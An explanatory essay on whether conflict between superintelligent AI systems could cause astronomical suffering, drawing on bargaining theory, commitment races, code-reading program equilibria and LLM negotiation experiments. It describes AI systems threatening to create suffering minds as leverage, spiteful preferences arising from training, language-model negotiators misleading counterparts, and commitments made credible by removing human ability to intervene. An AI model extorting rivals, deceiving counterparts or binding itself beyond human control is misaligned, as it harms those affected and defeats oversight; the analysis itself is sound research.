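# Would conflict between superintelligent AI systems often cause astronomical suffering? The case for doubt and the replies

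## What is the argument that conflict between AI systems could cause astronomical suffering?

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of astronomical suffering, meaning far more than has existed on Earth so far. Conflict between superintelligent AI systems (systems far more capable than any human at almost every task) is one of the possible causes that most worry researchers who study s-risks. If two such systems had incompatible goals, one might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the other gave way, and might carry out the threat if the other refused. Many people, including some who helped develop the argument, doubt that this would happen often. Most of the disagreement is about when making a threat is worthwhile, when it makes sense to refuse one, and why anyone would carry one out.

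### How much suffering counts

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, proposed essentially the definition above. They drew on earlier estimates that the future might hold as many as 10²⁵ minds around a single star, with tens of millions of galaxies open to settlement. At those numbers, suffering could be astronomical even if only a tiny share of minds were miserable. If one in a billion of the minds around a single star lived in agony, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

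So an s-risk is compatible with a mostly happy future. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, gives the example of an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. The paper counts this as an s-risk, although only about one being in ten billion is unhappy. It was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation devoted to reducing s-risks. By contrast, present-day animal farming does not count as an s-risk in Tobias Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018), which requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than what exists now.

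### Suffering by accident and suffering on purpose

Baumann sorts s-risks by their cause. Some suffering would be incidental, a by-product of an agent pursuing another goal. In factory farming, for example, the farmer wants cheap meat and has no interest in the animals' pain. An AI system might similarly run enormous numbers of simulated minds to predict how people or rivals will behave, without caring whether those minds suffer. Other suffering would be natural, like that of wild animals on distant planets, and would involve no powerful agent.

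Baumann calls the remaining kind agential, meaning that an agent causes suffering intentionally. Examples include sadism, hatred and revenge, as well as threats that one side in an escalating conflict makes to force the other to yield. Threats are unusual in this group because the agent making one need not want any suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, notes that AI systems that fail to reach a compromise might create suffering as a tactic even if none of them wants it for its own sake. Such a system would use suffering to get something else, such as territory or computing power.

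The case for doubt concerns only threats and retaliation between rivals. Someone could accept it and still worry about painful simulations, or about a sadist controlling a powerful AI system.

### The argument, step by step

In its proponents' terms, the argument is a short chain of events:

1. Several AI systems hold great power, and their goals conflict.
2. One of them cares about suffering, and a rival threatens to create a great deal of it, because that is what the target most wants to avoid.
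3. The target refuses the demand.
4. The rival carries out the threat.
5. The rival commands enough resources for the result to be astronomical.

Sotala and Gloor give a one-sentence version of this argument, in which a superintelligence comes into conflict with an actor that disvalues suffering and creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort that actor. In their version, the suffering could begin before the actor refuses any demand. A threatener can carry out part of a threat early to prove that it means the rest.

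In this argument, the target is vulnerable to threats because it cares about suffering. A system that cared only about making paperclips would have no reason to give in to a threat to torture simulated people. Sotala and Gloor discuss giving AI systems a simple "fallback goal" in case their main goals turn out to be faulty. They warn that reducing suffering would be a risky choice because, in a world with several superintelligences, it could give the others a reason to create suffering as leverage.

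The argument developed over roughly a decade, mostly among a small group of people. Althaus and Gloor credit Brian Tomasik with more or less coining the term in 2013. Their own article discusses extortion in a single sentence, which notes that an uncompassionate faction could threaten a compassionate one with terrible outcomes. A year later Sotala and Gloor, both then at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), listed extortion as one of four routes to mass suffering inside computer simulations. Baumann then wrote the first detailed analyses of when extortion between AI systems would benefit the extorter.

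Jesse Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, turned the worry into a research programme that drew on game theory and the study of international relations. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examined when engineers could do anything about it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system with broad abilities at or above human level.) The Center on Long-Term Risk holds, in *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, that several kinds of deliberately caused suffering are among the largest s-risks "in expectation", meaning when the badness of each outcome is weighted by its probability. This is a weaker claim than that they are likely.

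The work continues on a modest scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) says that staff had begun drafting policies for AI companies that would make destructive bargaining failures less likely, and that the organisation was trying to raise $400,000 for its 2026 budget.

### Alice's button

Galaxies and simulated minds make it hard to see the strategic problem, so a much smaller example from Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* is useful. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Baumann lists the payoffs in a companion piece, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*:

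| Outcome | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Nothing happens | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

"Nothing happens" covers two cases: Alice never makes the threat, or she makes it, Bob refuses, and she backs down.

Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. A threat here means a declared intention to harm another agent unless it complies with a demand, when carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off or no better off. A threat differs from a business proposal in how it compares with the default, which is what would have happened if Alice had pursued her own interests without involving Bob. By default, both keep their $10,000. Alice proposes to make Bob worse off than that, at her own expense, unless he pays.

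A trade leaves both sides better off than the default. Alice would not need the button to sell Bob a bicycle that he valued more than she did. Retaliation, like a threat, lowers both sides' payoffs when carried out, but it responds to harmful or uncooperative behavior by the other side. Suppose Bob had first stolen $1,000 from Alice, and she said she would press the button unless he returned the money. Most people would judge her very differently, even though the button and the sum would be the same.

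Whether a proposal counts as a threat or a trade depends on the default, and people disagree about how to define that. Baumann calls the notion vague. Once the button exists, Alice and Bob are in a sense bargaining over what he will give her not to press it, and the payoffs look the same as in a trade. Baumann also discusses laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. A perfect egoist would by default walk past a drowning stranger, so such a law technically extorts him. Hardly anyone objects, and Baumann suspects this is because the average person benefits from such laws. On that view, the line between legitimate and illegitimate threats depends partly on who benefits from the practice.

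Philosophers who study coercion have had the same trouble. Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, yet has only made them a worse offer. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Smith watches television, Jones strongly disapproves, and Smith proposes to change the habit for a fee, which counts as coercion on at least one philosophical account.

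The television case has an AI counterpart. Suppose a system runs painful simulations for its research and offers to stop if a rival that hates suffering will pay. If the system would have run them anyway, this is a trade. If it started them because it expected to be paid to stop, it is extortion. The rival may have no way of telling which it is, and so no way of knowing whether a rule such as "never give in to threats" applies.

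### Expected utility, commitment and equilibrium

The debate leans on three ideas from economics, and Alice's button is enough to explain all of them.

The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible results to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. Baumann assumes that Alice and Bob each value every extra dollar equally, so dollars can stand in for utility. Let p be the probability Bob assigns to Alice pressing the button if he refuses. Paying leaves him with $9,000 for certain, while refusing leaves him with $10,000 × (1 − p) on average, so refusing has the higher expected utility if p is below 10%.

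Once Bob has refused, however, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and does not bring her the $1,000. If she cares only about money and will never deal with Bob or anyone who hears of it again, she won't press, so Bob can refuse safely. To make her threat believable, she needs a commitment, a binding restriction on her own future choices that others can observe or verify. She might wire the button to go off at noon unless the $1,000 has arrived, and show Bob the wiring. But this is also dangerous to Alice. If q is the chance that Bob pays, she can expect $11,000 × q + $9,500 × (1 − q), which beats leaving Bob alone only if q is above one third.

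An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. If Alice must decide whether to wire the button and Bob must fix a policy, each without knowing the other's choice, there are two simple equilibria, neither of which ends in destruction. In one, Alice wires the button and Bob pays. In the other, Bob would refuse any threat and Alice leaves the button alone. If Alice wires the button while Bob is bound to refuse, they are not in equilibrium, since either could have done better by acting differently. This can still happen if each guesses wrong about the other.

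Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls that outcome costly conflict, meaning that it is worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached. Alice ends with $9,500 and Bob with nothing, when each could have kept $10,000. Proponents therefore need to explain how intelligent agents would end up there. Clifton's explanation builds on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 account of why states fight wars. Conflict can arise from private information, such as facts about an agent's strength, costs or resolve that the other side does not know. It can also arise because agents cannot make a binding promise of peace, or because they bind themselves to incompatible demands.

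### The reasons for doubt

Against the chain, sceptics have a number of separate arguments:

- Capable agents can usually find a bargain that each of them prefers to fighting.
- If a threat works, the threatener has no need to carry it out.
- Rivals gain nothing by threatening a target that they know will refuse.
- Designers could give an AI system an added, harmless goal that draws threats away from what they really care about.
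- Suffering may be a poor or costly weapon, depending on which rival it is meant to move and on the threat ratio, the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener (20 for Alice's button).
- A target may have no way to check whether distant minds are really suffering, so a threatener could bluff instead of creating them.
- A rival that does carry out a threat might devote only a small part of its resources to it.
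- Every step in the chain has to happen, so the whole chain is less probable than its least probable step.

Some proponents share part of this doubt. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He also does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since a wider range of opponents will accept fair ones. But he objects to treating the matter as settled, because the range of possible minds is large and some might judge the chance to exploit a rival worth the risk of a fight. In his guide to s-risks, he also grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. He still thinks they could deserve priority, partly because few people work on them and partly because avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than securing a very good one.

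## Would superintelligent agents bargain instead of fighting?

However a war ends, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome without fighting. If two superintelligent systems can both see this, they should settle, and then neither would have a reason to punish the other for refusing a demand. This is the most basic reason to doubt that their conflicts would turn catastrophic.

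In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treated the waste of war as the central puzzle about why rational states fight. He argued that the usual explanations don't solve it. People often say that states fight because no higher authority stops them, or because each side expects to gain more than it loses. Neither explains why the two governments don't sign a deal that would spare them both the losses of fighting.

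### The bargaining range

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute 100 units of some resource, such as computing power. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 units in the fighting. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than war would.

If A wins with probability p, and each side's losses from fighting, c_A and c_B, are measured as fractions of the stake, both sides would accept any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is the two sides' combined losses. A change in relative strength moves the range without shrinking it. With a stake of 100 and losses of 10 each, the range is 50 to 70 if A wins with probability 0.6, and 80 to 100 if A wins with probability 0.9. More destructive weapons widen the range.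 If each side would lose 25 in the first case, the range becomes 35 to 85. This is the sceptic's argument at its strongest, because superintelligent rivals could presumably do each other enormous damage, which would give them a very wide range of deals to choose from, and they should be better than any human diplomat at finding one.

Fearon needed three assumptions, all of which he considered mild. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The second is that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. The third is that the stake is divisible, or that the sides can compensate each other with something else, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska.

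The model also applies only if each side can hurt the other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies it to a war between AI systems and people, and restricts it to opponents of broadly comparable power. If A were certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it would accept nothing less than all 100 units. So the argument offers some reassurance about conflict between rivals, but very little about what a dominant system would do to a helpless one.

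If two sides fight when a deal would have left both better off, something must have stopped them from reaching it. Clifton lists four possible obstacles: private information, inability to commit, indivisible stakes and miscoordination (mainly incompatible demands). He argues informally that these are the only obstacles for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases, such as an agent that refuses to cooperate because it expects its opponent to punish cooperators. For every obstacle except miscoordination, advanced AI systems might have remedies that human governments lack.

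### When B does not know how strong A is

Suppose B no longer knows A's chance of winning, which is 0.6 if A is weak and 0.9 if A is strong. War with a strong A gives A an expected 80 and B an expected 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. B can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, which A accepts if it is at least as good as fighting.

| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | A accepts, B keeps 50 | A fights, B expects 0 |
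| 80 | A accepts, B keeps 20 | A accepts, B keeps 20 |

Let q be the probability that A is strong. The low offer is worth 50 × (1 − q) to B, and the high offer is worth 20 for certain, so B prefers the low offer whenever q is below 0.6. If q is 0.3, the low offer is worth 35 on average, and it leads to war 30% of the time. The low offer is then B's best choice, but whenever it leads to war, both sides would have preferred a split of 90 to 10.

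Whether these two fight depends on which A happens to turn up. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues more generally that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

A could tell B that it is strong, but a weak A would make the same claim, since it would get 80 instead of 50 if B believed it. B should therefore ignore the claim. Fearon saw the same problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing than talk because a bluffing government might not dare to do it, but mobilising also brings war closer.

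Sometimes the stronger side can't prove its strength without losing some of its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was much better than Russia believed. To prove it, they would have had to explain how they planned to win, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

### Showing strength without giving away secrets

Unlike human negotiators, AI systems might be able to let the other side examine their inner workings. Clifton suggests that they could make copies of themselves and let their rivals inspect the copies.

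In the 100-unit example, this could solve the problem. B could bind itself to give 85 to any A that proved its strength and 50 to any A that did not. A strong A would then get 5 more than it expects from war, B would keep 15 instead of nothing, and a weak A, unable to prove strength, would get 50. With many levels of strength, disclosure can spread downwards from the strongest agents, who reveal their strength first. The next strongest are then the strongest of those still silent, so they gain by revealing theirs too, and so on. Economists call this "unraveling". Where it works, the ability to prove strength is enough to make every agent's strength known.

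Proving one's strength does not always prevent a war, because the proof can also reveal a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a secret weak point in one of two places. Its neighbour has only an even chance of guessing the right place and will not risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. But inspectors who came to measure the country's army would also learn where the weak point was. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up at war with a neighbour that thinks it is weak.

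Revealing only part of the truth may not help either. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, gives the example of a village whose warriors are camped on a mountain. Warriors at higher altitudes are tougher, so any proof of their strength also reveals roughly where they are.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Each side chooses a commitment device, such as a computer program, that determines what to reveal and how to act, depending on the other side's device. If the devices are compatible, both sides reveal their private information and carry out the agreed settlement. A side that chooses an incompatible device learns nothing and faces punishment. The country in the example would show its army only to a neighbour that had already bound itself not to attack the weak point.

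They prove a "folk theorem" for these games, meaning a description of every result that could occur in equilibrium. A set of payoffs qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- Some joint policy, which may include shared randomisation, could produce it.
- Each agent, knowing its own private information but not the others', expects at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to hold its payoff down.

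Every such set of payoffs is an equilibrium of the game, and no other set is. These equilibria include settlements that waste nothing. The result is surprising because Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that ordinary bargaining can't always avoid waste. If a buyer and a seller each keep secret how much they value the item, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee in general that every worthwhile sale goes through.

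The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Agents must be able to reveal their exact private information but unable to fake it. They must also be able to make binding commitments that others can read, and they need a trustworthy shared source of randomness. DiGiovanni and Clifton call the framework an idealised standard and wrote that no AI system or human institution met it at the time. The theorem also does not establish whether agents would choose a peaceful equilibrium. The games have many equilibria, some wasteful, and the agents must settle on the same one.

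In the proof, a device cooperates only with the exact devices in the agreed set, which would be brittle in practice. The paper therefore includes a program that runs the other side's program to check whether it would disclose and cooperate. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheat could exploit this, but would gain at most ū × ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where ū is the largest payoff anyone can get. If ū is 100 units and ε is 1%, the maximum gain is about 2 units.

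A harder problem is showing that the code an agent has shared is the code that actually governs it. Sharing the code could also reveal the agent's secrets. To address this risk, DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a sealed box in which copies of both agents read each other's code in full and report the outcome to the originals. The copies are deleted if either tries to send out any other information.

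### Binding promises

Two systems with no secrets from each other can still fight if one of them will later have a reason to break a deal. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year, and that a war this year would decide both divisions. B would win a war now with probability 0.8, but A is growing so fast that it would win a war next year with probability 0.9. Each side would lose 10 units in either war, even if it won.

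If B attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year, and A need not offer it anything next year, since war would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B. So B attacks, which leaves A with an expected 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B everything this year and 60 units next year, for totals of 160 for B and 40 for A. A would promise those 60 units, but a year later it would have no reason to hand them over.

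Fearon argues that a declining state starts a preventive war to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack. Rapidly improving AI systems seem especially exposed to this problem. Goldstein points out that their abilities can jump as data and computing power increase, and that systems able to improve themselves might gain power exponentially.

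One remedy is for the rising side to give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers did something similar when they compensated each other for territorial gains. Clifton describes a more exotic option for AI systems, sometimes called a "value handshake", in which A and B jointly build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If they gave it control of the disputed resources, it would not matter if A were later tempted to break the treaty.

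Another remedy is to make promises in code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate and earn 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

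Tennenholtz's program would not cooperate with a rival whose code differed by a single space. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a more robust program, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and defects if it finds none. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of this program will find such a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

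All this assumes that each program sees all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues, who call this a strong assumption, also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. In their simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rose with transparency. But full transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the practical objection that agents may be unwilling or unable to reveal their source code, and that commitments built by different developers may be incompatible.

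### Indivisible stakes

Two sides may both want something they can't divide, such as a holy site or a throne. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because governments can usually trade one issue against another. When they can't, they can hold a lottery. If A gets a 60% chance of winning all 100 units, its expected share is 60 and B's is 40, compared with 50 and 30 from war. The odds are the same as in a war, but without the losses from fighting. Fearon notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

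Lotteries also help if an agent enjoys risk, which would violate one of Fearon's assumptions. Suppose A values x units at x²/100, so that 100 units are worth 100 to it but 50 units only 25. War is still worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A, and A would need about 71 units for certain to match that. B will give up no more than 70, so no split is acceptable to both. But the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than war for both.

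The loser of a lottery over an indivisible stake can still decide to fight, so Powell (2006) argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If AI systems can bind themselves to accept the result, indivisibility should cause them little trouble.

### Negotiations between language models

In experiments, present-day AI agents nearly always reach a deal when they bargain with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer with private information about demand negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller. The models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, leaving aside the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for theoretically ideal bargainers. Under the experiment's assumptions about impatience, the delay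 wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

More capable models did better, as the sceptical argument predicts. Before subtracting losses from delay, the strongest tier captured 98.9% of the gains and the weakest 91.0%. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

Tough bargaining did not hinder agreement either. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful model opened with extreme demands, then conceded enough to reach a deal. It won the largest share of the gains and had the highest rate of agreement. Even the strongest agents missed some gains from trade, as one would expect from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem when neither side can prove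 how much it values the trade.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had five models trade everyday goods such as rice and soap. Buyers and sellers closed between 97.5% and 100% of possible deals, although those with private information regularly misled the other side. Agents that did not know the other side's limit got better prices. They opened with more extreme demands, and their better-informed opponents tended to give way.

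The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit as both buyer and seller. When the trained model bargained with itself, it closed fewer deals than before, and the total gains fell by up to 14% of the gains available. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it suggests that training an agent to outdo its opponents can make agreement rarer.

Researchers have also begun to test whether models can use each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed language models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better. But these were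 ordinary Python programs, and a rival AI system's intentions might be hard to find in the weights of a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems could read each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand.

In all the buying and selling experiments, an agent that walked away lost only the deal. It could not attack its opponent and had no reason to fear an attack. The high agreement rates are encouraging evidence that agents can find a settlement, but they give little evidence of how agents behave when one of them can profit from looking dangerous. A 1% failure rate is also excellent for buying and selling, but it would be alarming if each failure were a war.

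### Why capable agents might still fight

The remedies above may come too late. Clifton imagines a period in which several AI systems are powerful enough to start a destructive conflict but can't yet inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. At that stage, they might be no better than humans at avoiding war. Even a system that knew how to make itself more transparent might put it off, because a rival could get ahead while it did the work. A sceptic can reply that such systems are not yet superintelligent and would probably control far fewer resources than the argument for astronomical suffering requires. But a commitment they made then could still bind their much more powerful successors.

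Other obstacles might never go away. In the far future, an AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that the only way to discover it would be to run simulations that need a lot of computing power. A rival might also be unable to check that the civilisation had disclosed everything. Greater intelligence might not help much, since the civilisation it was trying to understand would also have become more complicated.

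Improving agents' ability to commit does not always reduce the danger. Clifton warns that if threats become more credible before the other remedies are in place, agents may make them more boldly, and the losses from conflict could grow. Some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's unpublished models had this result.

The sceptical argument also assumes that both sides dislike fighting. Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for preferences that make an agent less averse to fighting, such as spite, a liking for risk, or a determination to go on punishing an opponent rather than settle for less. Suppose that in the original example, where A wins with probability 0.6, A counts each unit that B loses as a gain of one unit for itself. War leaves A with an expected 50 units and B with 30, so A will now accept a split only if it comes out at least 20 ahead, which means getting 60 or more.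 The range of acceptable deals shrinks from 50–70 units for A to 60–70. If B is equally spiteful, it will not let A come out more than 20 ahead, so the only deal left is 60 to 40, and both sides are indifferent between that and war.

Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would be so spiteful that it would lose nothing by fighting. Milder spite is more plausible. It could come from training that rewards a system for beating others, since an agent can improve its relative score by harming its competitors even if it also harms itself. Evolutionary theorists have described similar pressures in animals. A system might also pick up human biases from its training data and treat them as values. Developers could reduce the first risk by avoiding training environments that reward harming competitors. Mild spite narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. This does not cause a war by itself,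 but it makes the other problems worse, because a small misjudgement of the other side's strength is then enough to leave no acceptable offer.

The remedies do least to prevent miscoordination. Fearon assumed that the two sides will reach a peaceful equilibrium if one exists, but Clifton does not. In the original example, every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war, but A prefers 70 and B prefers to give only 50. If each commits to its preferred split before it knows what the other has done, they will fight, even though neither has private information and both can keep their commitments.

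## Can demands clash even when both sides can make binding commitments?

Clifton argues that better disclosure and more credible promises can't rule out incompatible demands, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what the other side has committed to. This is the proponents' main reply to the hope that superintelligent agents would bargain instead of fighting.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining problems from collective action problems. In a collective action problem, everyone prefers the same outcome and only needs a way to reach it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is usually an example, and programs that can read each other's code can solve it. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are better for everyone than fighting, but the two sides disagree about which to choose. DiGiovanni thinks growing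 capabilities should help agents solve collective action problems, which he describes as posed by nature, but he sees no guarantee that they will eliminate bargaining problems, which are posed by other agents.

### A game of Chicken

The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each can insist on 90 or yield.

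| | B yields | B insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yields | 50 each | A gets 10, B gets 90 |
| A insists | A gets 90, B gets 10 | 0 each |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B insisting. Insisting is worth 90 × (1 − p) to A, and yielding is worth 50 × (1 − p) + 10 × p. Insisting is better whenever p is below 0.8. If each side thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will insist, each expects 63 from insisting and 38 from yielding, so both insist and get nothing.

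Neither agent made a mistake given what it believed when it chose, so economists would call insisting optimal *ex ante*. It was not optimal *ex post*, given what the other side actually did, because yielding would have earned 10. DiGiovanni thinks many people overlook this difference when they find it implausible that very smart agents would fight.

Recognising that B faces the same payoffs and may be thinking the same thing, as a sceptic might suggest, doesn't tell A what to do. If A concludes that B will insist, A should yield. If B foresees that, B should insist, which gives A a reason to become an agent that never yields. The two can clash even when their beliefs are accurate. In one equilibrium, each side insists with probability 0.8, so they collide 64% of the time and average 18 units each.

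How much each side would lose in a collision matters a great deal. If each would lose 1,000 units, A should insist only if it thinks the chance that B will insist is below about 4%. This helps the sceptic, since a war between superintelligent systems could do enormous damage to both. It helps much less if only B would lose 1,000, because A's threshold then stays at 80% and A has more reason to expect B to yield. A system that cares about suffering could be in B's position when it faces a rival that doesn't.

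### The race to commit first

A driver can win at Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this creates a race among "consequentialists", meaning agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore take most of the gains, so each wants to commit as early as possible, perhaps before thinking it through.

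A's commitment comes first if B has learned of it, or predicted it, by the time B chooses, even if A commits later by the clock. Thinking for longer can then itself leave B worse off, because B might work out that A will insist and find that its best choice is to yield.

Two agents that make commitments without knowing about each other can do terrible damage even if neither is trying to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war.

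These standards can differ. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and A can use all of it but B can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 66.7 of a possible 100 and B gets 33.3 of a possible 50. If each side insists on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 116.7 units. Both standards are respectable, and economists have used them for decades.

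One objection is that a superintelligence would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that all the agents would benefit if everyone thought for longer before committing, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than the rest. Even systems wiser than people might therefore bind themselves too early. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that humans are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI system could do so by altering its own code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Luckily, she couldn't commit to it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene to stop it, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI systems.

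*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) An agent has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, but it can put off looking for a very long time and use that time to think carefully and choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other side's.

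The reply's proposal for demands that still overlap is graded punishment. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, a small loss. But losses grow quickly as the demands rise. If both demand 55%, they keep 35% each, and if both demand two thirds, they keep nothing. In the clash between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky standards, A would keep about 33 units and B about 17, so half the computing power would be lost.

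Within days the reply's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any opponent that had bound itself irrevocably without knowing about the exception. This would avoid some collisions without encouraging such commitments, since only opponents unaware of the exception would benefit. But if enough agents added the exception, those that committed blindly and early would get their way. The author still thought the graded punishments might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

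### Would capable agents settle on the same demand?

A common proposal is for every agent to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones, perhaps accepting them occasionally but too rarely for anyone to gain by making them. If everyone did this and had the same idea of fairness, demands would never clash. DiGiovanni objects that an agent can adopt this policy only for itself. To avoid a fight, it needs the other side to arrive at the same policy independently or adjust to it.

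Some people expect sufficiently capable agents to converge on one way of making decisions, so that an agent that chose to be fair could infer that its counterpart would too. DiGiovanni doubts this for several reasons. Systems may have to bargain over high stakes long before they are that capable. Even if two of them accepted the same decision theory, they might model the situation differently, give weight to different evidence, or use different shortcuts when the exact calculation was too hard. And no bargaining method is best against every opponent, so a system whose early rivals mostly gave way would learn to demand more than one whose rivals mostly fought back.

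The fair agent also can't count on its opponent adjusting. It refuses to let its demand depend on its opponent's, to avoid being exploited, and its opponent may refuse for the same reason. One reader objected that an agent could look at the other's source code, see that it would reject a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni replied that an agent already committed to a high demand could hope for the same reaction from the fair agent.

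### Updateless agents

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its particular situation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Once the agent knows the coin landed heads, it gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

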